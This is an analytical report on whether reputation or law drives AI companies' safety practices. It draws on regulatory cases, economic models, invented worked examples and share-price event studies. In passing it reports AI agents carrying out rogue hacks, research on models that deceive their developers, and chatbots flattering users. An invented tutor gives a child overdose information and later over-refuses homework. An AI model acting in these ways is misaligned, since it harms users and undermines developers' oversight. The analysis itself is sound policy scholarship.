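# Reputation and Law as Drivers of Safety Behaviour at AI Companies

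## The two kinds of pressure and how to tell which one worked

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves how long to test a system before release, what to let it do and how to describe it to the public. Many people try to change those decisions. Customers cancel subscriptions, employees sign open letters and journalists publish embarrassing stories. Regulators demand documents, prosecutors sue and judges issue orders. Much of this pressure falls on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

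Laws written for such models are recent. California, New York and Illinois had enacted them by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union could enforce its AI Act against model developers only from August of that year. Older law on consumer protection, negligence and fraud already applied, but it wasn't written for these systems. Much therefore depended on AI companies being careful because they wanted people to trust them, though a company can also earn trust by only appearing safe, which costs less.

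Reputational enforcement happens when people who are free to deal with a company or not, and the press that informs them, punish or reward it. Legal enforcement is binding action under law: orders, fines, settlements, judgments, licence and export decisions, and the investigations that lead to them. A customer can leave for any reason or none, and the company cannot appeal. An official can act only when a law covers the facts, and sometimes none does. For example, California's new AI safety law did not cover the hacks that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When a law does apply, the company can't avoid it by finding other customers.

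A trading partner is anyone who deals with the company by choice, such as a subscriber, business client, employee or investor. Third-party harm is harm to people who have no dealings with the company and so cannot punish it by leaving. A subscriber who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot can cancel. If a fraudster uses the same chatbot to write to a pensioner who has never opened an account, the pensioner cannot cancel but can sue, complain to an official, or talk to a reporter and hope that the company's customers care.

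The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares, shows how differently investors and everyone else fare. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it said little about the risks to everyone else. That is slightly harsh, since the filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Anthropic listed those among the risks to its business, which securities law requires companies to disclose to investors.

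### Who applies pressure, and with what

The speeds in this table are rough, and single cases can run much faster or slower.

| Who | What they can take from the company | How fast | What they go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Subscriptions, usage, recommendations | Hours to days | Their own experience, headlines |
| Business customers | Large contracts, or easy contract terms | Weeks to months | Security reviews, the company's documents, news |
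| Staff | Their labour, and the company's appeal to recruits | Days to weeks | Inside knowledge, which they may not be free to share |
| Investors | Capital, or cheap capital | Minutes if the shares trade publicly, otherwise at the next funding round | Filings, private briefings, news |
| Press | Nothing directly; it moves everyone else | Hours to months | Leaks, public records, interviews |
| Regulators | Money, and permission to keep a product on the market | Weeks for a question, months or years for a penalty | Documents and access that they can compel |
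| Attorneys general (the chief law officers of US states) | Penalties and changes of practice, through a lawsuit or settlement | Months to years | Subpoenas, complaints, news |
| Courts | Damages, and freedom to continue a practice | Days for an emergency order, years for a final judgment | Sworn testimony, internal records |
| Export authorities | Foreign sales, or a whole release | Days | The government's own assessment, often secret |

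Shapira (2014), in *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, defines a company's reputation as the set of beliefs that outsiders hold about its quality, and a reputational sanction as outsiders lowering their opinion of the company and becoming less willing to deal with it. Trading partners act on guesses about the future, so bad news harms a company little if they read it as one employee's mistake, and a lot if they read it as a sign of how the company works. Outsiders usually learn what happened long before they learn who knew about it and when, so they punish some companies that had bad luck and forgive some that have deep problems.

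Customers also have options short of leaving. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its filing that its dispute with the US Department of War over military use of its models could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that a reputation for safe development would probably help a company attract talent and customers, and that safer development would reduce the risk of a damaging incident. The paper offers these as reasons why companies might do safety research, but does not measure either effect.

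Officials can compel companies to answer questions, and they can start quickly. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission says the office can also take stronger steps, such as getting access to a model to evaluate it, ordering a company to reduce a risk, imposing fines, and requesting that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Access to a model can extend to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and a company that answers a request for information incompletely or misleadingly can be fined for that alone.

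This matters because companies choose what they volunteer. The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their agents after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A customer would have had to rely on the voluntary disclosures.

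Punishing a company takes longer than questioning it. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in mid-November, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Three months from announcing an investigation to filing a lawsuit is quick, but a judgment would still be far off.

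Maximum penalties vary widely. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity might well cost it more than the penalty. No company would ignore the maximum fine in Europe, which is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

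### Why the two are hard to separate

The same event often creates both reputational and legal pressure. Shapira's *Reputation Through Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) notes that news that makes customers and investors react may also prompt a lawsuit or an investigation. In January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool, Grok, appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If a company changes course after such an event, both the press and officials can claim credit.

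The law also shapes reputation. Investigators and opposing lawyers can obtain internal emails that let outsiders revise their first opinion of the company. Shapira calls this the law's "second opinion" and thinks it is often the better one because it draws on evidence that reporters never had. But lawsuits seldom break the news. In a study of financial misconduct that he cites, they did so in only 6.4 percent of revealed violations, and they trailed the first news by a median of 23 days and an average of 150. Those figures concern accounting and securities cases, so they may not apply to AI. If the order is similar, though, anyone judging by dates alone will credit the press and customers with nearly every early change.

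Companies can see legal action coming and may change their behaviour before it happens. This effect is called the shadow of the law. A company that withdraws a feature two days after a bad story may be worried about losing subscribers, or its lawyers may expect action from the attorney general. When the US government used an export control against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now think twice before shipping its next model. This was one analyst's guess, but if he was right, a government order to one company could delay a release at another without any official writing to the second company.

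In Europe, the law can influence companies even before regulators use their formal powers. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, an informal discussion between its staff and a developer about the developer's obligations. If that isn't enough, it may turn to its formal powers. A company that improves its testing after such a discussion will look to outsiders as if it acted voluntarily. The same applies wherever companies care about their standing with officials. *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct* includes regulators, along with customers, among those whose continued goodwill a corporation relies on.

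The prospect of a court case also affects public criticism and how companies respond to it. Shapira argues that journalists and watchdog groups check their claims more carefully when a court may later establish the facts, and that companies deny less when their own records might contradict them. If so, we can't learn what reputation would do without the law by observing it in a country with working courts.

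Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so it makes more sense to classify each act than the institution. The Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. Any unhappy customer might do that, but the department's formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", which the company has challenged in court, is legal enforcement. Legal enforcement can also damage a company's reputation, and Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended.

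Financial pressure also combines law and reputation. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected an AI agent's failure to affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or damaged trust among business customers. An investor who sells after an accident is responding to all of these risks together.

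Sometimes neither pressure did much. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes a product more useful. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. They add that leaders and staff may care about the risks themselves. A company might have made the change anyway, and the outcry might have affected only when it was announced.

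### Six questions to ask of a case

1. What triggered the pressure? If the crucial fact came out through a subpoena, the law deserves some credit even where customers did the punishing.
2. Who applied it? A client that can cancel a contract has a hold on the company that an angry stranger lacks.
3. What changed, and how soon? A change within two days is too early for most court orders. It is also too early for much engineering, unless the company had the work ready.
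4. Was legal action already under way or threatened? A relevant statute, a pending bill or an investigation of a competitor can be threat enough.
5. Did the change last? Reporters move on to other stories, whereas a court order binds until it expires or a judge lifts it.
6. Did it alter the system or its testing, only a policy or disclosure, or only words? Policies include safety frameworks, in which companies say which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards they will then apply. A company that offers words or a policy in place of a real change may be safety-washing: presenting itself or its work as safer than it is, as a polluter might greenwash.

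Tallow, an invented company, sells a homework tutor to schools in several countries. On 2 March a newspaper reports that the tutor told a thirteen-year-old how many of her brother's prescription tablets she could take. Two school districts suspend their contracts on 4 March, and the chief executive apologises that evening. On 11 March Tallow publishes a policy on child safety. On 20 March a state attorney general demands documents. On 10 April Tallow adds a filter that blocks questions about doses, and begins testing every new version with child-safety specialists. The attorney general closes the inquiry in November without a penalty. In December Tallow loosens the filter because pupils complain that it refuses their chemistry homework, but keeps the tests.

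A news story prompted the first pressure, which came from the reporter and the school districts. They got an apology in two days and a policy in nine, before any official had acted in public. The filter and the tests went further, changing the system and how Tallow checks it, and they came three weeks after the attorney general's demand. The demand may have caused them, but a filter may also just take five or six weeks to build, in which case Tallow could have started before the demand.

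Work orders dated 5 March would show that the engineers started before the demand arrived, though Tallow's lawyers might have predicted it on the first morning. If the company added the filter only in that state, the law looks like the main cause. If it added the filter in every country, customers look likelier, unless a single version was cheaper to run. The company loosened the filter in December, a month after the inquiry closed, which suggests that the inquiry had kept it strict, but a build-up of chemistry complaints could equally explain the change. The company kept running the tests after the inquiry closed, so it must have another reason to, perhaps the school contracts or the fact that the tests catch ordinary bugs.

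A fair assessment would credit the press and the schools with the apology and probably the policy, and would credit both them and the attorney general with the filter. Credit will be divided in most real cases, because the six questions can rule out some explanations but usually leave more than one.

### What case reports miss

The press reports on companies that back down, but usually not on petitions that companies ignore or accidents that someone prevented by delaying a release. This is selection bias, because the cases that reach the public differ systematically from the ones that don't.

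News coverage can make pressure on AI companies look much more effective than it is. Suppose 100 campaigns press AI companies to change something, 10 succeed, and reporters cover every success but only one failure in ten. The public record will then contain 10 successes and 9 failures, so pressure will seem to work about half the time when it works one time in ten. Coverage can also understate the effect of pressure, because when fear of a scandal or a fine stops a company from releasing something dangerous, reporters have nothing to cover.

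Reporters also choose which companies to watch. Shapira cites research on accounting scandals in which large, well-known companies drew more negative coverage for smaller irregularities. By analogy, a famous chatbot's minor lapse may get more attention than a serious flaw in little-known software, and a collection of AI cases will over-represent the most famous companies.

Some evidence of legal pressure is also hidden from the public. According to CalMatters, California exempts from its public records law both the incident reports that companies file under SB 53 and the reports that employees make under the whistleblower rules. Settlements can also hide facts. Shapira argues that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and large defendants both gain from settling fast for a high sum and keeping the damaging details out of public view. The public record therefore probably understates how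 often officials get what they want from companies without publicity, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

Case reports can still show that a kind of pressure can work, and how, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Estimating that requires making a list of companies or promises before the outcomes are known, then checking every entry.

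## When economic theory expects reputation to work and to fail

Economic models describe fairly precisely the conditions under which reputation restrains companies, but they don't show how often public pressure changes an AI company's behaviour. The main condition is that the people harmed by a bad product are also the people who can stop buying it.

### How repeat custom keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market in which no court enforces promises, managers care only about money, and customers can't judge a product until they have bought it. To make the punishment for cheating as harsh as possible, Klein and Leffler assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear about it at no cost, never forget it and stop trusting the firm's promises of quality.

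Reputation also fails to keep firms honest under perfect competition, because the price falls to the average cost of production. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by selling one batch of cheaply made goods at the price of good ones. Firms stay honest only if they earn a premium and the future premiums they would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

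Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, turned the premium into a formula. (Carl Shapiro is an economist, and no relation to the theory of Shapira, the legal scholar.) Let c be the cost of making a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that a firm can sell, and i the interest rate over one round of production. A cheat collects the price minus c₀ once and then leaves the market. An honest firm collects the price minus c in every round. Honesty pays as long as

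price ≥ c + i × (c − c₀)

and competition from new firms stops the price from rising any further. If the good product costs $100, the bad one $60 and the interest rate is 5 percent, the price will be $102. Two dollars a sale keeps the firm honest.

A premium this small is enough to keep sellers honest because customers discover bad quality after a single round. If they needed ten rounds, the premium would have to be about $25. If they noticed bad quality only one time in ten, it would have to be $20. Shapiro uses a safety feature as his example of a quality that customers may miss even after buying the product.

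Reputation should work well to discipline the kinds of quality that customers can quickly observe. A programmer who pays for an AI coding assistant finds out within hours whether its code runs, and can switch to a competitor the same day. But the programmer will probably never learn whether the model would help a stranger make a nerve agent, or whether the company skipped the test that would have shown it. Customers also need to know which company to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the guilty firm bears only part of the loss. For example, a passenger who gets a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot may not know whose model produced it.

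Law can reduce the premium needed to maintain a reputation. In Shapiro's model, a legal minimum standard raises c₀, so a seller saves less by cutting quality. If the worst lawful product cost $80 instead of $60, every premium in the example would halve. The standard also hurts customers who would have preferred the cheap product it removes from the market.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company that pays for it

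The victims in these models are all customers. To bring in everyone else, consider a company that cares only about money and is deciding whether to buy a safeguard. It will buy if

C ≤ D × (r × R + s × F)

where C is the cost of the safeguard and D is the amount by which it lowers the chance of an incident. R is the reputational loss, meaning the fall in the company's value beyond expected fines, damages and repair costs. F is the legal penalty, and r and s are the probabilities that R and F follow an incident. The legal half has the same form as the model in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where a firm adds the cost of care to the payment it expects to make. That payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller.

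In this example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point. An incident would cause $20 billion in harm to third parties. The company would then face a 60% chance of a $2 billion reputational loss and a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the maximum per violation under California's AI safety law.

The reputational part is 0.6 × $2 billion, or $1.2 billion, and the legal part is 0.3 × $1 million, or $300,000. One percent of the total is about $12 million, of which the fine accounts for $3,000. The company declines to spend $50 million to save $12 million, although the safeguard would spare everyone else $200 million of expected harm. If only the fine were raised, it would have to reach about $12.7 billion to change the company's decision.

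| Change to the example | Value of the safeguard to the company | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | No |
| The reputational loss follows every incident | $20 million | No |
| The fine rises to $100 million | $12.3 million | No |
| The company owes the full $20 billion of harm | $72 million | Yes |
| It owes $20 billion but can pay only $8 billion | $36 million | No |
| It can pay only $8 billion, but the chance of a penalty rises to 50 percent | $52 million | Yes |

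Better journalism would not change the company's decision in this example, because the company declines even if the reputational loss is certain to follow an incident. The condition does not include the $20 billion of harm. That harm affects the company only if a court makes the company pay, or if customers, staff and investors react to it. R measures their reaction, and nothing ensures that a larger harm produces a larger reaction.

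Competition can also raise C. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* in 2019, when all three worked at OpenAI and little regulation dealt with AI. The paper argued that AI companies had the usual incentives to be careful, but in a weaker form, because buyers could not judge a complex model and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. If one company cut its testing to release sooner, its competitors would have reason to cut theirs, and all of them might end up with riskier products than any of them wanted. Drug companies also gain from being first, but according to the paper, they don't race in the same way because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

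In the example, suppose the safeguard delays a release by a month and the company loses $300 million of business to a competitor. C becomes $350 million, and the fine needed to outweigh it rises to about $113 billion. Much of the $300 million goes to the competitor, so society loses far less than the company does. A rule that imposed the same month of testing on everyone would remove most of the company's loss, because no competitor would gain a lead. This argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

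### Companies too poor to pay

A fine of $12.7 billion has no more effect on a company worth $8 billion than a fine of $8 billion would. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only what it has. It may therefore build a plant it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, a firm with few enough assets takes no care when it is liable for every accident regardless of fault.

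A negligence rule does better, because a firm that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose the safeguard cuts the chance of an incident from 2 percent to 1 percent for the company that can pay only $8 billion. Buying it halves the company's expected legal bill if the company owes a penalty after every incident, but eliminates the bill if the company owes a penalty only when it lacked the safeguard. The penalty needed to persuade the company to buy therefore falls from $12.7 billion to about $6.3 billion, which it can pay. However, a court has to know that a careful company would have bought this safeguard, and that is easier to establish for brakes than for a six-month-old method of training language models.

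Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause have little reason to insure against it. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The law can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, and *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies. A minimum level of assets may shut out small firms whose activities are worth having. Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can't, the insurance makes the firm less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer of AI companies could probably check whether a filter is running, but would find it harder to check whether managers listen when an engineer asks for a delay.

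### When a promise tells outsiders something

The condition assumes that outsiders react only after an incident. They would rather know beforehand which companies are careful, and careful companies would like to tell them, but careless companies can make the same claims.

Michael Spence analysed this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't observe an applicant's ability, but a degree can be evidence of it if able people find it easier to earn one. This holds even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as the degree is worth earning for able applicants and not for the others. Economists call this a costly signal, although it depends on the difference in cost between the two kinds of applicant.

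Suppose a safe lab and an unsafe lab would each win $30 million in contracts by looking safe. Publishing a safety framework costs each of them $1 million in staff time and lawyers, so both publish one, and customers can't tell from the frameworks which lab is safe. Now suppose each lab can let outside testers block its releases. The safe lab expects a few short delays that cost it $10 million, while the unsafe lab expects to fail the tests often, at a cost of $80 million. Only the safe lab accepts, so customers can now tell the two apart.

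A framework can become a costly signal if lying in it is expensive. With a 30 percent chance of a penalty, the fine for a false statement would have to exceed about $97 million for the unsafe lab to prefer publishing nothing. A $1 million fine would barely reduce its incentive to publish.

*Decoding Intentions*, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in October 2023, applied the theory to AI. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar, giving up a chance to be first. Outsiders had to rely mostly on voluntary promises at the time, so it was useful to ask which promises a company would lose something by breaking. The example also shows that such signals are hard to verify. Only the company knows how much it lost by delaying,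 and a product that isn't ready looks much the same from outside as one held back on principle.

Klein and Leffler describe another signal that customers can read without inside knowledge. A firm that spends heavily on brand assets it could not resell if it closed will lose that money if its customers leave, so the spending shows them that the firm expects to be in business for a long time. Expensive advertising can therefore reassure buyers even when it contains no information, but only about faults that would make customers leave.

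### Work that outsiders cannot see

If reputation rewards only the safety work that outsiders can observe, the result can be worse than if it rewarded none. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in 1991. When an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, paying for the measured task draws effort away from the other. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary is sometimes better than a bonus.

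In an invented example, a safety team divides 100 weeks of work between stopping a chatbot from insulting people, which reviewers notice, and finding out whether the model would deceive its own developers, which they don't. Each week of the visible work prevents one unit of harm, and each week of the hidden work prevents three. Without bonuses, the team splits its time equally and prevents 200 units. When the company starts to pay bonuses for good reviews, the team moves to 80 weeks of visible work and 20 of hidden work. Every review improves, but the total harm prevented falls to 140 units.

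The safety research that AI companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 loosely fits this pattern. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. They found that 39 percent were about improving the use of human feedback in training. They note that such training makes chatbots less likely to offend users and so prevents embarrassing incidents. One paper was about deliberately building deceptive or otherwise misaligned models to study them. None dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or with how to use a model safely when its developer does not trust it.

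That count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work. Companies also had reason to favour human feedback because it makes their products more useful. The theory also has an exception. If the same tests reveal both rude and deceptive answers, rewarding the visible work produces more of the hidden kind too. Whether pressure for visible safety does harm therefore depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap, which no general model can determine.

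### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many people use an AI model through another firm's product, such as a travel agency's booking assistant. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses such a market, with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. When the assistant gives bad legal advice, the travel agency suffers the reputational loss or the penalty, and in the paper's basic model the provider suffers neither.

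The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally decides how much to produce. Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety data grows, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. The provider's data helps every firm, though less per item than a firm's own data, which fits its business better.

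The provider still has a reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble, but it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $50 million of safety work by the provider would save ten firms $10 million each (these numbers are invented too). If the provider's bargaining power lets it keep 40 percent of the $100 million gain, it earns only $40 million and doesn't do the work. The firms would be better off if they jointly covered the $10 million shortfall, but each one bargains separately, and only after the provider has made its decision.

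The firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. But each firm aims for a certain total level of safety and supplies only what the provider has not. If its target is 100 units and the provider supplies 30, the firm adds 70, and if the provider supplies 40, it adds 60. More effort by the provider therefore raises total safety only once the provider's contribution alone exceeds the firms' target.

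Some of Tsoy's results are less intuitive. Fiercer competition can lower total spending on safety, because it reduces the profits that pay for it. The provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies often bill. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the new cost and everyone is as well off as before. That last result would probably not hold if the firms were too poor to pay, a possibility Tsoy leaves out. The provider would then have to cover damages that a small firm could not have paid.

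In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents increase safety spending, and so do minimum standards strict enough to bind. If the standards are too strict, firms may stop using the AI model or its provider may leave the market. Tsoy notes that weak regulation could reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, and attributes the different result partly to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

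Tsoy assumes that regulators detect every violation, that AI does not drive any firm out of business, and that accidents are fairly small and become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. The model excludes catastrophes. It is therefore a reasonable guide to bad advice and offensive answers, where reputation already has most of its effect, but not to the $20 billion incident in the earlier example.

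### Where the law does worse

In the cases so far, the law mostly makes up for reputation's failures. It makes companies pay for harm to strangers and penalizes false promises, but officials often lack the information this requires. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator knows how dangerous firms are on average but can't tell them apart, so it sets one standard for all of them. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each firm knows its own risks and adjusts to them.

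Shavell concludes that it is usually best to use both liability and regulation. The regulatory standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms are rarely sued or can pay very little, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) finds that these considerations favour direct regulation of serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, regulation should cover rare AI disasters that could bankrupt the company responsible, while a chatbot's ordinary mistakes can be left to lawsuits and customers.

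The companies may not know their own risks either. In 2019, Askell and colleagues warned that even people who understood the technical details would struggle to predict how a neural network might fail, so an overconfident company could spend too little on safety without meaning to. A regulator with the same difficulty could be too strict or too lax. They also expected slow rules to fall behind the technology, and companies to move to countries with weaker rules. These were forecasts, but a rule that names particular tests can still go out of date while every company complies with it.

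Schwartzstein and Shleifer model judges and regulators who sometimes misjudge whether a firm should have taken a precaution. If a useful activity is worth more to society than to the firm, fear of a mistaken verdict can deter the firm from doing it. It may then be better for a regulator to approve the firm's precautions in advance and for the law to bar lawsuits against the firm. Whether this improves matters depends on how competent the regulators and courts are.

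Customers can leave a company without proof of wrongdoing or a law to cite. Klein and Leffler say that their model fits best where quality is hard to measure, as with the taste of a hamburger. Much of what people want from an AI system is also hard to measure. A judge would have trouble deciding whether a chatbot flatters its users too much, but a user who is tired of the flattery can stop using it.

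The most awkward problem with heavy penalties is that they make hiding an incident more valuable. In the original example, with a 2 percent chance of an incident, suppose the company could spend money on secrecy instead of the safeguard, and so halve the chance that an incident leads to a reputational loss or a fine. With a fine of $1 million, secrecy is worth about $12 million to the company, nearly all of it in protected reputation. With a fine of $12.7 billion, secrecy is worth $50 million, the same as the safeguard. If secrecy costs less than the safeguard, a company that cares only about money will choose it and leave the risk of an incident unchanged. Raising the fine further doesn't help, because it increases the value of both choices equally. Making incidents harder or more expensive to hide does help, for example by punishing a failure to report more severely than the incident itself,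 and by protecting employees who report it anyway.

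## Statistical studies of reputational losses, fines and publicity

In theory, customers and investors punish a company that harms them but mostly overlook harm to others. Economists have tested this on banks, manufacturers and polluters, usually by measuring how far share prices fall when misconduct becomes public. The evidence fits the theory fairly well, although the studies of harm to third parties are fewer and weaker than people sometimes assume. Very little of the evidence concerns AI developers.

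### How an event study works

An event study compares a share price after some news with the price expected from the wider market's movement. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use a standard version. They find the day on which the public learned of the misconduct, then take 260 trading days from before the announcement and measure how the company's shares usually move with the market. For any later day,

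abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

where R is the return on the company's shares, M is the return on the market, β is how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their average drift when the market is flat. The sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the news is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a regulator announces that an invented bank, worth $10 billion, sold unsuitable pensions. The bank's α is zero and its β is 1.2.

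| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.2% | −4.0% |
| After the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% |

The abnormal returns add up to −5 percent, or $500 million. The bank must pay a $60 million fine and $90 million in compensation, and spend $50 million repairing its sales systems. The remaining $300 million is the reputational loss, which is what investors expect the bank to lose because customers leave or demand better terms, lenders charge more and good staff go elsewhere.

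Nobody observes that $300 million directly, and any error in the other figures makes it wrong too. If investors had expected a fine of $200 million, $140 million of the supposed reputational loss was actually an expected legal penalty. The $300 million also includes profits that the bank gives up by ending a lucrative practice.

Chance movements in share prices are another problem. If the bank's shares typically move 1.5 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, they typically move about 2.6 percent over three days, and a move of 5 percent or more in either direction would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Averaging over 40 companies cuts this noise to about 0.4 percent, so a study of that size can detect smaller losses than a study of one or five companies.

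### False accounts and mis-sold pensions

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases between 1978 and 2002 in which US federal authorities took action against a company for misreporting its finances. The legal penalties were light. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and fines and class-action settlements together averaged about $23 million per company.

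News of these cases came out in stages, over more than four years on average, so Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns from all the announcement dates in each case. Share prices fell by an average of 25 percent on the day of the first sign of trouble, which was often the company's own admission.

Part of any such fall just corrects an earlier overvaluation. In the paper's illustration, managers inflate a company's value from $150 to $165. When the truth comes out, the price should fall by $15 even if nobody thinks any worse of the managers. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this part from the assets each company later wrote off.

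They had enough data to divide up the losses of 384 companies, which totalled $152.5 billion. The companies' shares fell by an average of 38 percent. Fines accounted for about 3 percent of the total loss, class-action settlements for about 6 percent and the correction for about 25 percent. The remaining two-thirds, or $101.5 billion, was the reputational loss, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

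That figure includes things most people wouldn't call reputation, such as the cost of new financial controls and the time managers spend on the investigation. False accounts also often hide a failing business, and about a third of the companies went bankrupt. The fall in the share price might therefore reflect news of the failure more than distrust of the managers. But among the 194 companies that survived, the reputational share of the loss was even higher, at 73 percent, so bankruptcies can't explain the whole result.

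I would worry more about which cases got into the sample.

The authorities don't publish the cases they drop, so the sample leaves out the mildest ones. Armour and colleagues cite a later study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith of a large sample of corporate lawsuits. It found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

Britain offered a cleaner test. Until about 2011, its Financial Services Authority normally kept an investigation secret until it had finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so investors didn't have to guess the fine. British shareholders also hardly ever sued.

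Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements by the authority and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases in which the news was already public and 15 in which something else made the result hard to interpret, such as an unspecified amount of compensation. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and in the other 14 it had wronged third parties. The table gives the averages as percentages of the company's value.

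| Who was harmed | Change in share price over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | None | None (a gain of 0.43%) |
| Either (all 40 cases) | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

The companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their value, yet their shares did not fall but rose slightly, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues also checked whether the losses in the other group were lost profits from practices that the companies had to stop. If so, the most profitable kinds of misconduct should have produced the largest losses, and they didn't.

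The paper's best-known result is that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. Its conclusion describes the loss as nine times fines and compensation combined, but the ratio calculated from the table is about five. Either ratio is easy to misread, because a high ratio can simply mean that fines are low. If the regulator had fined these companies ten times as much and the reputational loss had stayed the same, the loss would have been slightly smaller than the fine, but reputation would have restrained the companies just as much.

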